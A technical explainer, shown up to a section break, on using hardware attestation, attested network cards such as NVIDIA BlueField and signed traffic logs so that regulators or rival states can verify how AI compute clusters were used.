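# Hardware attestation for verifiable compute: attested network cards, trusted execution and physical observation

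## What a verifier needs to know and how hardware attestation works

In hardware attestation, a computer signs a statement about the firmware and software it has loaded so that someone else can check it remotely. It began as an ordinary security measure. For example, a company might refuse network access to a laptop whose firmware looks wrong. AI governance researchers want to use it for the harder task of verifying what a large computing cluster did without relying on its owner's word. The main alternative is to record or fingerprint the traffic on the cluster's cables and check it against what the owner declared. Each approach requires the verifier to trust something different, and much of the disagreement in the field is about which of these things deserves trust.

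The terms "prover" and "verifier", common in this literature, come from computer security. The prover runs the cluster and makes claims about its use. The verifier wants assurance that those claims are true and complete. A prover may be a company or a state, and a verifier may be a customer, a regulator, a rival state or an inspectorate that acts for several states.

### Four claims in one sentence

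Take a company with ten thousand AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. It tells a regulator that last month this cluster served one declared model to customers and did nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the checking of AI rules into four parts, and the company's sentence comes apart along the same lines:

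- Accuracy: the declared work happened as described. The declared model produced those outputs, and not a cheaper or a more dangerous one.
- Compliance: the declared work broke no rule. If the rules require a safety test before deployment, the model passed it.
- Completeness: nothing undeclared ran on this cluster, such as a training run at night when customer demand was low.
- No hidden cluster: the company has no second set of chips somewhere else doing what it promised not to do.

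Accuracy, compliance and completeness can fail separately. A company can describe its work accurately and still be in breach, hoping that nobody will notice a missing approval. It can also be accurate and compliant about everything it declares, but train a forbidden model during the hours it leaves out. Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish with hardware evidence, because a signed record of what a machine did reveals little about what it did at unrecorded times. The verifier therefore has to account for every machine for the whole month.

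No device inside the declared cluster can rule out a hidden cluster elsewhere. That evidence has to come from outside sources, such as inspections, intelligence services or whistleblowers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies are involved in chip production.

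Baker and colleagues also explain why a verifier must check all four claims. A prover that wants to cheat will violate whichever claim is least likely to expose it. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, the whole scheme has roughly a 20% chance of catching a cheater. This rule of thumb ignores a prover that spreads small violations over several claims. Their analysis covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A violation on fifty chips could go undetected, and would be hard to distinguish from noise with some of the methods.

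### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation uses three standard pieces of cryptography. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. So a hash can identify a piece of firmware without revealing it. It can also serve as a commitment, because a prover that hands over the hash of a record cannot later substitute a different record.

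A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the right party held the key.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the checker has decided in advance to trust. For a server component, the root key usually belongs to the manufacturer.

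### Secure boot and remote attestation

Many devices have both secure boot and remote attestation, but the two do different jobs and have different security requirements.

Secure boot is a start-up process that refuses firmware without a valid signature. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the device holds only the public key, typically in read-only memory. At start-up the device checks the signature and stops if the check fails. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that the device therefore stores no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading the public key. To get past secure boot, the attacker must overwrite that key or make the processor skip the check.

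However, the regulator in the example cannot tell from outside whether the cluster's machines enforce the secure boot check. For the regulator to find out, the device has to sign a report with a private key stored inside it. That key can leak without any visible change to the machine, and anyone who extracts it can sign any statement on any computer, without the original device. Scher and Thiergart give an example from a related proposal, in which chips report their own location. An owner who had extracted the key could make a chip appear to be in a country it had left.

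Attestation alone does not stop a device from running unapproved firmware. Without secure boot, the device will load any firmware it receives and correctly report the hash. Baker and colleagues therefore want AI chips to have both secure boot that at least shows evidence of tampering and a private key that the prover can neither read nor replace. They add that a verifier that distrusts the manufacturer might take over firmware approval if the chip lets its owner revoke the old approval key.

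### One attestation exchange

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023. In that vocabulary, an exchange involving a single component in one of the company's servers runs as follows.

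1. In the factory, the manufacturer installs a private key in the device, or the device generates its own. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. In the IETF's terms the manufacturer is the Endorser and the certificate is an Endorsement.
2. At start-up, code in read-only memory hashes the next program to run, the bootloader, and records the hash where the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader then hashes the operating system before starting it, and the chain can continue up to individual applications. Each recorded hash is a measurement.
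3. An appraisal service, which is the software that checks attestation evidence, sends the device a nonce: an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
4. The device, or Attester, signs the measurements and the nonce together. The signed bundle is the Evidence.
5. The appraisal service follows the certificates up to a root key it already trusts, checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Then it compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash that approved firmware should produce. A Reference Value Provider, usually the manufacturer again, publishes those values.
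6. The service issues an Attestation Result, and the Relying Party decides what to do about it.

The IETF calls the appraisal service the "Verifier", while the AI governance literature uses "verifier" for the regulator, whose role the IETF calls the "Relying Party".

If every check passes, the regulator knows that somebody with the certified private key signed those hashes after the challenge went out. This shows that the device loaded approved firmware, provided that the key never left the device and the code in read-only memory measured the firmware correctly, but the exchange tests neither condition. The verifier has to trust the key storage and the read-only code because nothing beneath them checks them. Such components are called roots of trust, and Birkholz and colleagues note that usually only the manufacturer's Endorsement supports them. A manufacturer that generates keys outside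 the device and copies them in has to guard every copy. Even if the chip generates its own key, an attacker on the production line might get a certificate for a different key that the attacker controls.

The company's claim was about last month, but the nonce establishes only when the device signed the measurements, not when it took them. They may date from a start-up weeks earlier or from one the day before. A server that ran forbidden software through most of November and restarted with approved firmware on the 30th will pass a challenge on the 1st of December. To cover a month, the verifier must either challenge the device at short and unpredictable intervals or require approved software that keeps and signs a log of its work. Baker and colleagues envisage such a log when they describe verification built into AI chips. The regulator then depends on the quality of the logging software,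 because a matching hash shows which software was loaded but not whether it works properly. Unless that software also hashes the model it loads, the Evidence does not identify the model.

### Where the devices sit

A data-processing unit (DPU), also called a SmartNIC, is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It sits inside a server, where traffic enters and leaves, and a modern one has its own key and certificate chain. DPUs are appealing for verification because they handle the server's traffic without running on its main processor.

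A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that shields programs and data from the machine's operating system and operator. It is part of the chip that does the computation, which is the central processor or, in recent designs, the accelerator. It can produce signed reports of what it has loaded.

A network tap sits on the cable, outside the servers, and copies the link's traffic for recording or analysis. It needs no cooperation from the machines at either end. What a tap can help verify depends on where it is placed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts taps on every link between the data centre and the outside world to catch the results of undeclared work as they leave. It aims for accuracy and completeness and leaves hidden clusters out of scope. Baker and colleagues focus more on taps between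 the accelerators, where the traffic reflects the computation itself.

### Five adversaries

A statement such as "the key is secure" is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. For hardware attestation, the most useful way to classify attackers is by which parts of the system they can access.

| Adversary | What it can touch | What normally stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Whatever the cluster exposes to a network, such as login services and management interfaces | The hardware, and any privilege it cannot gain through a flaw or a stolen password |
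| Hostile host software | Everything the server's operating system controls: ordinary memory, drivers, which programs run and when | The inside of a TEE or a separate card, unless the isolation has a flaw |
| Operator in physical possession | All of the above, plus circuit boards, memory modules, power supply and the chips themselves, with no time limit | The manufacturer's own keys and factory |
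| Vendor, or whoever can compel it | The keys that sign firmware and certificates, the list of reference values, the chip's design | The delivered machine, except through updates |
| State that reaches the supply chain | Chips and boards before delivery: design files, fabrication, packaging, shipment | Very little in principle; cost, time and fear of discovery set the limits |

The rows do not form a strict ranking, because an attacker can have one capability without another. A vendor under a secret court order may never go near the building, and a technician with a soldering iron may have no influence over any vendor.

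Verification also changes who the adversary is. Everyday cloud security treats the operator as the party under attack, or at worst as careless, but for a regulator the operator is the prover and so the potential adversary. The operator chooses the host software and owns the machines, so it holds the second and third positions in the table from the start, whether or not it ever uses them. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, and that a careful organisation may therefore trust only devices on its own premises. A regulator cannot do that with somebody else's cluster. It needs either chips that resist attacks by their owner or some say over custody, meaning who physically controls the machine and whether anything protects it from tampering. For Birkholz and colleagues, such chips need specialised protection against attacks such as opening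 the chip's package or disturbing its power supply and clock.

A different scale for grading attackers appears in the wider AI security literature. RAND, a US research organisation, used it in a 2024 study of how to protect the trained parameters, or weights, of AI models from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, with OC5 defined as "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels to analyse the theft of research ideas. A state that gains access to the supply chain is an OC5 actor on almost any reading.

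But the two ways of sorting measure different things. The OC levels grade skill and resources, and RAND mostly pictured a foreign state trying to steal weights unnoticed from a company trying hard to stop it. A state that breaks an AI agreement may own the building, employ the guards and have years to work on its own chips. RAND warned that its analysis understates the problem for organisations whose own government's intelligence services operate at home. The attestations of a cluster built to withstand OC5 thieves therefore might not convince a rival. When a device is said to "resist OC5", it matters whether the OC5 actor was assumed to be outside the site or in control of it.

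### The prover who fears discovery

A verifier does not always need to make cheating impossible. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. This attacker falls between the two that cryptographers had usually studied, the semi-honest party, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious party, who may do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary fairly described many business, political and diplomatic settings, where being caught damages a party's reputation.

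Their definition quantifies this with a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If some strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε × p. Allowing some cheating to succeed makes more efficient protocols possible. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and the other party opens all but one, chosen at random. With ten copies, a single doctored copy has a one in ten chance of being the one left unopened and so going undetected.

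The same logic applies to a cluster that produces too many records to check in full. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier opens k of them at random, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges catch misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a very large cluster needs no more challenges than a small one. But if only 0.01% of the records are false, the same 3,200 challenges have about a 27% chance of catching the misreporting. Sampling also cannot detect traffic that left by an untapped cable, because that traffic is not in the pool of records.

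The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain. Suppose a prover gains G if a violation goes undetected, and gains nothing and loses L if it is detected. If the verifier detects violations with probability ε, the prover expects to lose by cheating when L is greater than G × (1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 0.96, the penalty need only exceed a twenty-fourth of the gain. At 0.5 it must exceed the gain, and at 0.1 it must exceed nine times the gain. For a state that believes it is on the way to a decisive military advantage, G may be so large that no available penalty would deter it. A state that has decided to leave an agreement openly is not a covert adversary, so this calculation does not apply to it.

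An owner who extracts the secret key from an attesting device without leaving traces can forge reports with almost no chance of detection, whatever the verifier does with nonces and certificates. The risk of being caught would therefore not deter a covert adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues, by analogy with nuclear safeguards, that governance hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. That seems right for a covert adversary, provided somebody actually inspects the seals. Baker and colleagues also say that tamper-evident features need random inspections.

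### Who would use the evidence

Cloud customers have the easiest problem. A bank that rents accelerators wants to know that the host cannot read its data and that the service runs the model named in the contract. Ruiloba Portilla notes that a provider could swap in a cheaper model and customers would have no reliable way to tell. These are accuracy claims about the customer's own work. The bank does not need to know what the provider's other machines are doing, and it usually trusts the chip's manufacturer.

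Regulators also need to verify compliance and completeness. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a company could appear to stay under that threshold by leaving out a training run. Ansari reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures reported by the companies, with no independent technical check. Exporters have a related interest, since a buyer of restricted chips could use attestation to show that it is using them as promised.

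Rival states need all four claims, and they may not agree on a manufacturer to trust. Scher and Thiergart analyze how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement, assuming that any cheater would be a well-resourced state. When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, international proposals for governing compute were still concepts or in early negotiation, so no such agreement was close.

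*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) estimated that the technology was not yet ready for states to verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably would be after about five years of serious effort.

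## The case for attested network cards

Some of the hardware that such verification would need is already on sale. Most traffic entering or leaving a server passes through a network card. If each server's card were a data processing unit (DPU), and an inspector could trust the computer inside it, the inspector could record this traffic without trusting the servers themselves.

### A second computer inside the server

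NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, also makes the BlueField line of DPUs, which it promotes for ordinary security. Security software normally runs on the machine it protects, so an intruder who takes over the machine can switch the software off or feed it false data. BlueField runs separately from the server's operating system and keeps working after an attacker takes that system over. Because traffic passes through the card, the card can count, filter or block it regardless of what the server's software does.

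The company's monitoring program, DOCA Argus, runs on the card, where it monitors traffic and also reads parts of the server's main memory directly. It identifies the server's Linux kernel version, uses a map of that version to find the records of running programs, and compares SHA-256 hashes of those programs with a list of expected hashes. A verifier could use this to connect the traffic to the software that produced it. But this looks like the weaker half of the case, because the map fits a standard kernel, and a prover that writes its own kernel could leave innocent-looking records where the card reads them. Also, most of an AI computation takes place in the accelerators' memory, not the server's.

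NVIDIA sells these features largely to cloud companies that want protection from their own tenants. The tenant rents the server, and the cloud company administers the card. In verification, though, the prover controls both, so isolating the card from the server gives a regulator little by itself. Isolation helps only if the regulator can find out which software the card runs without taking the prover's word for it.

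### How DICE turns code into keys

BlueField-3 supports DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. DICE makes a device's signing keys depend on the exact code the device has loaded.

Each chip starts life with its own random secret, S₀. Only the first code to run after a restart can read it. That code hashes the next program, computes a new secret from S₀ and the hash, and then blocks access to S₀ until the next restart. Each program does the same for its successor:

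S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(code₁))

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(code₂))

and in general Sₙ = HMAC(Sₙ₋₁, H(codeₙ)). Here H is an ordinary hash function and HMAC is a keyed one, which mixes a secret with a message so that nobody without the secret can compute the result. Each layer of code uses its own secret as the seed for a signing key pair. The same secret always produces the same keys.

A toy version shows what happens when someone changes the code. It uses multiplication instead of HMAC and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 997. S₀ is 523, and the two programs have the hashes 214 and 381.

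- With the original code, S₁ is the remainder of 523 × 214, which is 258. S₂ is the remainder of 258 × 381, which is 592.
- Now someone alters one byte of the first program. Its hash changes completely, say from 214 to 865. S₁ becomes 754 and S₂ becomes 138, although the second program is the same as before.

Both layers will generate signing keys that differ from the original card's, so the altered card cannot sign as the original. In the toy version, anyone who knows S₂ and the hashes can work back to S₀. HMAC prevents this in practice because nobody knows a feasible way to reverse it.

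The one-way property makes some failures repairable. Suppose the second program has a flaw that leaks S₂. An attacker who has S₂ cannot compute S₁, so a corrected second program gets a fresh secret that the attacker does not know. The old key will still produce valid signatures, so the appraisal service has to reject every certificate that names the flawed version. A leak of S₀ cannot be repaired this way, because whoever reads it can compute the keys for any firmware, including firmware that the card never ran.

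### BlueField-3's certificates

A key derived in this way is useful to a verifier only if a certificate connects it to the card and to the code. BlueField-3 uses a chain of six certificates, numbered L1 to L6 in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*.

| Certificate | Origin | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Part of the card's firmware image | Upper links of NVIDIA's chain |
| L4 | Installed during production, in write-protected memory | Connects the chain to the manufactured card |
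| L5 | Made at start-up, in volatile memory | Contains FWID-0, a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware code that can change |
| L6 | Made at start-up, in volatile memory | Contains FWID-1, a hash of the runtime firmware; its private key signs the measurements |

FWID stands for firmware identifier, and both identifiers are 384-bit hashes. A different FWID-0 means that the hardware configuration or the early firmware has changed, while a change only in FWID-1 points to the firmware that runs afterwards. L5 and L6 disappear when the card loses power, and the card recreates them at the next start.

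Appraisal software that strictly follows the Trusted Computing Group's registry would misread the identifiers in BlueField-3's certificates. BlueField-3 follows a draft of the group's specification and puts the identifiers in a certificate field that the registry reserves for a different kind of record.

The card can also hold certificate chains that a customer supplies. A regulator that had inspected a card might use this to certify the card under its own authority. It would then rely less on NVIDIA's certificate authority, though it would still rely on NVIDIA's chip.

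### Fetching the evidence

The card delivers its certificates and measurements through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating the components of a computer. DMTF, an association of technology companies, maintains it. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274*, the implementation supports eight requests. They work as follows, in a typical order.

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle which version of the protocol and which algorithms the two sides will use. NVIDIA's devices use SHA-384 for hashing and an elliptic-curve signature called P-384.
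2. GET_DIGESTS returns hashes of the certificate chains on the card. A requester that already has a chain can skip the download.
3. GET_CERTIFICATE returns the chain itself, from L1 to L6.
4. CHALLENGE makes the card sign a fresh random number, which shows that it holds the private key for the last certificate.
5. GET_MEASUREMENTS returns the measurements, with a signature that also covers a nonce.
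6. RESPOND_IF_READY lets the requester come back for an answer that the card needed more time to prepare.

A remote regulator has to send these requests through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote administration, because it cannot reach the card directly. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes this route for BlueField. The client logs in, sends a 32-byte nonce and specifies which measurements to return. The BMC starts a task, collects the signed response and returns it when the task finishes. This route supports only NVIDIA's own certificate chain, so a regulator's chain in another slot would need a different route.

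The prover administers the controller and can refuse or delay a request, but it cannot change the measurements in transit without invalidating the signature. The controller has its own firmware and root of trust, so a careful verifier would request evidence from both the controller and the card. The verifier should also choose the nonce itself, because if it accepted one from the prover's controller, it could not tell a new answer from an old recording. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a switch command that has the controller generate the nonce if the caller leaves it out.

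### What the card measures

BlueField-3 reports eleven measurements, listed in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements*. The most useful are the hashes of three pieces of firmware: one for the security controller, one for the network hardware and one for the Arm processor cores that run the card's operating system. Two others are a version number and a device identifier. The remaining six are hashes of the individual card's settings. Two of these cover its rollback counters, which stop anyone from reinstalling old firmware, and four cover its security configuration.

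The verifier needs reference values to interpret the firmware hashes. NVIDIA publishes them as a CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), using version 06 of the IETF's draft format. A CoRIM contains one or more records called CoMIDs, each with the expected values for a device's hardware and firmware. BlueField-3 has separate CoMIDs for its network hardware and for the rest of the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, the format allows both signed and unsigned files. A verifier should not accept an unsigned file received through the prover.

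The CoRIM has values for the firmware hashes, the version and the device identifier, but none for the six hashes of settings, which can differ from card to card. A verifier could record those six at an initial inspection and investigate any later change, but it would have no published values to check the first readings against.

In the IETF's vocabulary, NVIDIA is both the Endorser and the Reference Value Provider for these cards, meaning that it certifies each card's key and publishes the firmware hash the card should report. This is convenient for a bank or a cloud customer, but a rival state would probably want its own engineers to examine the firmware and compute the reference hash. That requires access to the source code and a build process that gives the same result every time.

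### The card's own operating system

None of the eleven measurements covers the card's operating system, usually Linux, or the applications that run on it. This is a serious gap for verification, because any program that recorded traffic would be one of those applications.

BlueField does check signatures during start-up. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how code in read-only memory hashes a public key, compares the hash with a value in the chip's fuses, and uses the key to check the first program. Each program then checks the next. NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes how signature checks extend to the boot loaders and important operating system files if the owner has enabled and configured the feature. But these checks produce no evidence that a remote party can examine, and the card's owner manages its boot images and their keys. A prover could sign an operating system that reports false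 traffic figures, and all eleven measurements could still match.

It looks possible to close this gap, because NVIDIA has closed most of it in its switches. According to NVIDIA's *TPM*, each stage of a switch's start-up hashes the next and records the hash in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signs them on request. The last stage measured is the operating system's kernel. BlueField-3 has an optional software TPM, which the owner can enable in a start-up menu. NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE* explains how to enable it, but not how to record the start-up of the card's operating system in it. Somebody would have to build that recording, extend it from the kernel to the logging program, and connect the TPM's key to the card's certificate chain.

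### Which devices support attestation

By March 2026, NVIDIA listed SPDM attestation for three generations of its ordinary network cards (ConnectX-7, -8 and -9), for BlueField-3 and for the NVLink 6 switch chip, which connects accelerators to one another. Support for BlueField-3 was new. Version 4.0 of NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements*, which NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* dates to December 2025, still listed it as planned for a future release.

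The switch tray of the GB200, a rack-scale AI system, has five sources of evidence. Four use SPDM and cover the firmware of the management controller, a programmable chip, the tray's processor and the switch chips. The fifth is the TPM, which covers the operating system's boot loaders. Other companies have begun to support SPDM too. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes measurement requests for its Alveo accelerator cards.

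DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4, while BlueField-3 still uses version 1.1. The specifications have also become an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). This might help two states negotiate, since neither would have to adopt the other's protocol.

Newer cards also report more. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* adds hashes of the firmware configuration and plain security version numbers, so a verifier can reject firmware older than a known fix. It also includes the status of the card's debug tokens, which unlock support functions or debug firmware, and shows whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. This is especially useful to a verifier that must guard against the card's owner, because an owner with debug access may be able to do things that approved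 firmware would otherwise prevent.

### What BlueField-4 changes

A large AI cluster has two networks. The front-end network connects servers to users and storage, and a faster back-end network connects accelerators in different servers so that they can work on one model. Until now, cloud companies have used DPUs to manage the front end, while separate cards, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs, have carried the back-end traffic under the control of software on the server.

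BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and handles up to 800 gigabits per second. Its main new feature for verification is Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture), which connects the DPU directly to the server's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs so that the DPU can configure and monitor them and the server's operating system cannot. NVIDIA describes this as the first time that a DPU "controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". This removes an obvious way for hostile host software to bypass the card.

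In Astra, however, the DPU sets the rules for the SuperNICs but the SuperNICs still move the back-end data, so the DPU can control traffic without inspecting it. A program on the DPU could probably collect traffic counts from the SuperNICs, but hashing every byte would require either doing it on the SuperNICs or sending a copy of the data through the DPU. Administrators also program the rules through a port on the DPU, and in verification those administrators work for the prover.

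Astra comes only with some systems in NVIDIA's Rubin generation, according to the company's June 2026 datasheet for BlueField-4. The datasheet also lists attestation with SPDM 1.1 and 1.2. The list of supported devices in NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* includes BlueField-3 but not BlueField-4, so it is unclear exactly which measurements BlueField-4 reports.

### A signed traffic log

Attestation alone covers only start-up. To provide evidence about a month of work, the card must also run a program that keeps records. The following design shows what such a program could do with a DPU in every server.

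1. The prover and the verifier agree on the source code of a small logging program and a stripped-down operating system for the card. Both compile the code and confirm that they get the same hash.
2. At start-up the card measures its firmware, the operating system and the logging program. The logging program generates a signing key inside the card, and the card includes the public half in its signed evidence.
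3. Every second, the program closes a record. It contains the card's identity, a record number, the bytes sent and received, a hash of the traffic in each direction and the hash of the previous record. The program signs the record and sends it to the verifier.
4. The prover stores the raw traffic for an agreed time. The verifier picks records at random and requests the traffic behind them, then hashes what it receives and compares the result with the record.
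5. For some of those samples, the verifier or a machine that both sides trust repeats the declared computation and checks that the same inputs give the same outputs.

Each record contains the hash of the previous one, forming a chain, so the prover cannot remove or replace a record without breaking every link after it. The card signs records even when there is no traffic, so if somebody unplugs it for a night, the verifier sees that thousands of records are missing.

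The log is small. With 384-bit hashes and a P-384 signature, a record takes about 280 bytes, so each card produces about 730 megabytes in a 30-day month. The company with ten thousand accelerators, at eight per server, would produce less than a terabyte of records a month. The traffic itself is much harder to store. A card running constantly at 800 gigabits per second would carry 360 terabytes in an hour and about 260 petabytes in a month. The prover could keep the raw data only briefly, so the verifier would have to choose its samples within hours.

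It is also unclear whether the card's processor cores could hash traffic at the full rate. The BlueField-4 datasheet lists hardware acceleration for encryption but not for hashing, so this would need testing. If the cores were too slow, the program might hash a random selection of packets, but it would have to keep the selection hidden from the server.

The byte counts are useful even without the raw traffic. A server that generates 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 1.7 gigabytes of text a day. If its card counted a terabyte going to an outside address, the company would have to explain the excess. The verifier can also compare the counts from both ends of a connection. If one card recorded 40 gigabytes sent and the other recorded 30 received, at least one record is wrong or something on the way removed data. Counts are less useful within the cluster, because training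 and serving large models both now spread work over many servers. Heavy internal traffic therefore does not prove that a forbidden training run took place.

If the server encrypts its traffic before the card receives it, the card hashes unreadable data, and the prover has to hand over the decryption keys along with the samples. Letting the card do the encryption avoids this.

### What the verifier knows and what it must assume

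A verifier that has made all these checks has learned a good deal. A card with a key that NVIDIA certified started with the agreed software, and that key signed an unbroken series of records. Where the verifier took samples, the prover produced traffic that matches the hashes. The conclusion that the records describe what the server really sent and received depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody has taken the signing key, or the secret from which the card derives it, out of the card.
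- NVIDIA, or anyone able to compel it, has not certified a false key or published a false reference value.
- The agreed software has no flaw that would let the prover alter it after start-up. It also gives administrators no way to log in and change it.
- The card is in the declared server, with the declared cables attached.
- The traffic that matters passes through a card with the logging program, which is not true of the fast links between accelerators in one rack.

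The design is strong against a remote intruder or hostile host software as long as the agreed software is sound, because neither can touch the card's key or its start-up code. An operator who physically holds the card can attack the key directly and rearrange the cables. A vendor can deceive the verifier by issuing one false certificate, and a state that reaches the supply chain may be able to do the same by altering the chip. The design therefore suits a cloud customer, and a regulator that trusts the chipmaker and has some say over custody of the hardware. It is less suited to rival states, because it depends on the assumptions they are least likely to share.

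### Research designs

University researchers have designed cards that reduce some of these assumptions. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) focused on reducing the amount of code that a verifier has to trust. They built their card on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. As each message passes from the server's memory to the network, a small circuit in the card computes an HMAC over the message, a counter and the card's identity, and attaches the result. The receiving card recomputes the HMAC and checks that the counter follows the last one.

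This lets a recipient forward a message so that others can still confirm who sent it, and it prevents a sender from giving different recipients different messages under the same counter value. With both guarantees, a group of machines needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f that misbehave arbitrarily, whereas classical protocols need 3f + 1.

The trusted core has 2,114 lines of code. A comparable system that runs its whole application in a TEE has about 2.3 million, nearly all of them in the operating system. Giantsidi and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that no sequence of steps in their model breaks the guarantees. The proof covers the protocols for start-up, attestation and messages, so it would not reveal a mistake in the circuit that implements them.

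Giantsidi and colleagues report that TNIC achieved up to six times the throughput of TEE-based versions, but those versions ran the main program outside the TEE and called into it for every message. When they put the entire application inside a TEE, it ran 2 to 2.5 times faster than the TNIC version, although with far more code to trust and no protection if that code misbehaved. The system tests also ran on ordinary servers that imitated the card's delays, because the team did not have enough cards. Message delay with TNIC was 3 to 20 times that of an untrusted card of the same type, because the HMAC computation for a single message cannot run in parallel.

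Two of TNIC's test applications come close to the signed traffic log. One is an append-only log in which each entry gets an HMAC and the next counter value. The log can sit in the server's ordinary memory because the server cannot alter an entry undetected. In a test with 100 million entries, the system added about 158,000 entries a second, compared with 790,000 without the protection. The other application gives each machine a witness, which replays the machine's log through a reference copy of the program and looks for differences. Auditing after every message accounted for about a quarter of the total delay.

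Two features of the design would make it awkward to use for AI verification as it stands. The replay needs a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but large AI computations often differ slightly from run to run. The HMAC also uses a secret that both ends share, so a regulator would need its own trusted card to check the records. One card supports up to 32 connections at once. Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the operator may try to reprogram the card, but they trust its physical package, manufacturer and supply chain.

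The signed log also requires the prover to replace its usual management software on the card with the agreed operating system. Otherwise, the logging program would need protection from that software. In *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024) showed that commercial cards poorly isolated the programs running on them. On a Marvell LiquidIO card, their malicious program searched the shared memory, found another program's packets and corrupted them. It also stole the rules that a security program used to recognise threats. On a Netronome Agilio card, one program overloaded the internal connections until the card crashed and needed a power cycle. They had no BlueField card to attack. They judged from its design that it was the best isolated of the commercial cards, but that its management software could still read and change the programs it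 managed.

S-NIC adds hardware that gives each program exclusive use of certain processor cores, memory and accelerators, and locks out even the card's operating system. When the hardware loads a program, it hashes the code, the data and the rules that select which packets the program will receive. The program can later have this hash signed and use it to set up an encrypted connection with a remote party. In simulations, the isolation reduced throughput by less than 1.7%, while the chip needed up to 8.89% more area and 11.45% more power.

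On such a card, a verifier's logging program could run next to the prover's management software without depending on it. But because the program is isolated, it receives only the packets that its rules select, and the prover may run other programs on the card that send and receive their own packets. The signed hash would confirm that the logging program was genuine, but not that it received all the traffic. A card for verification would need an additional rule, enforced in hardware, that sends a copy of every packet through the logger. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the chip has no bugs and resists tampering by its owner.

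S-NIC protects software on a card's processor cores. *SNO*, by Liao, Wu and colleagues, extends this protection to circuits that a customer loads into an FPGA card. The cloud company controls the part of the FPGA that handles all input and output, so it could ordinarily read everything that the customer's circuit sends or receives. SNO puts an encryption layer between that part and the customer's circuit. The card first checks and decrypts its start-up software with a key from the factory. A manager program, inside a TEE on the card's processor, then signs a hash of that software together with the customer's challenge and sets up a shared secret with the customer. The customer uses this secret to encrypt the circuit before sending it to the card.

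Liao and colleagues simulated the circuit to measure the effect on five typical packet-processing tasks. Average delay rose by 7.7% to 143.2%, depending on packet size, but the increase never exceeded 96 nanoseconds, far less than the several microseconds a task saves by running on the card. The physical prototype covered only start-up and the loading of circuits. The encryption engine they tested keeps up with a 25-gigabit network, a small fraction of the bandwidth an AI server uses.

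SNO would let a verifier load its own logging circuit without showing it to the prover. However, Liao and colleagues designed SNO for an "honest-but-curious" cloud company, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to read data it should not. A prover that wants to hide a training run has an incentive to break the procedure, for example by sending packets around the logging circuit, and SNO has no mechanism to stop it.

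## The case for trusted execution on processors and accelerators

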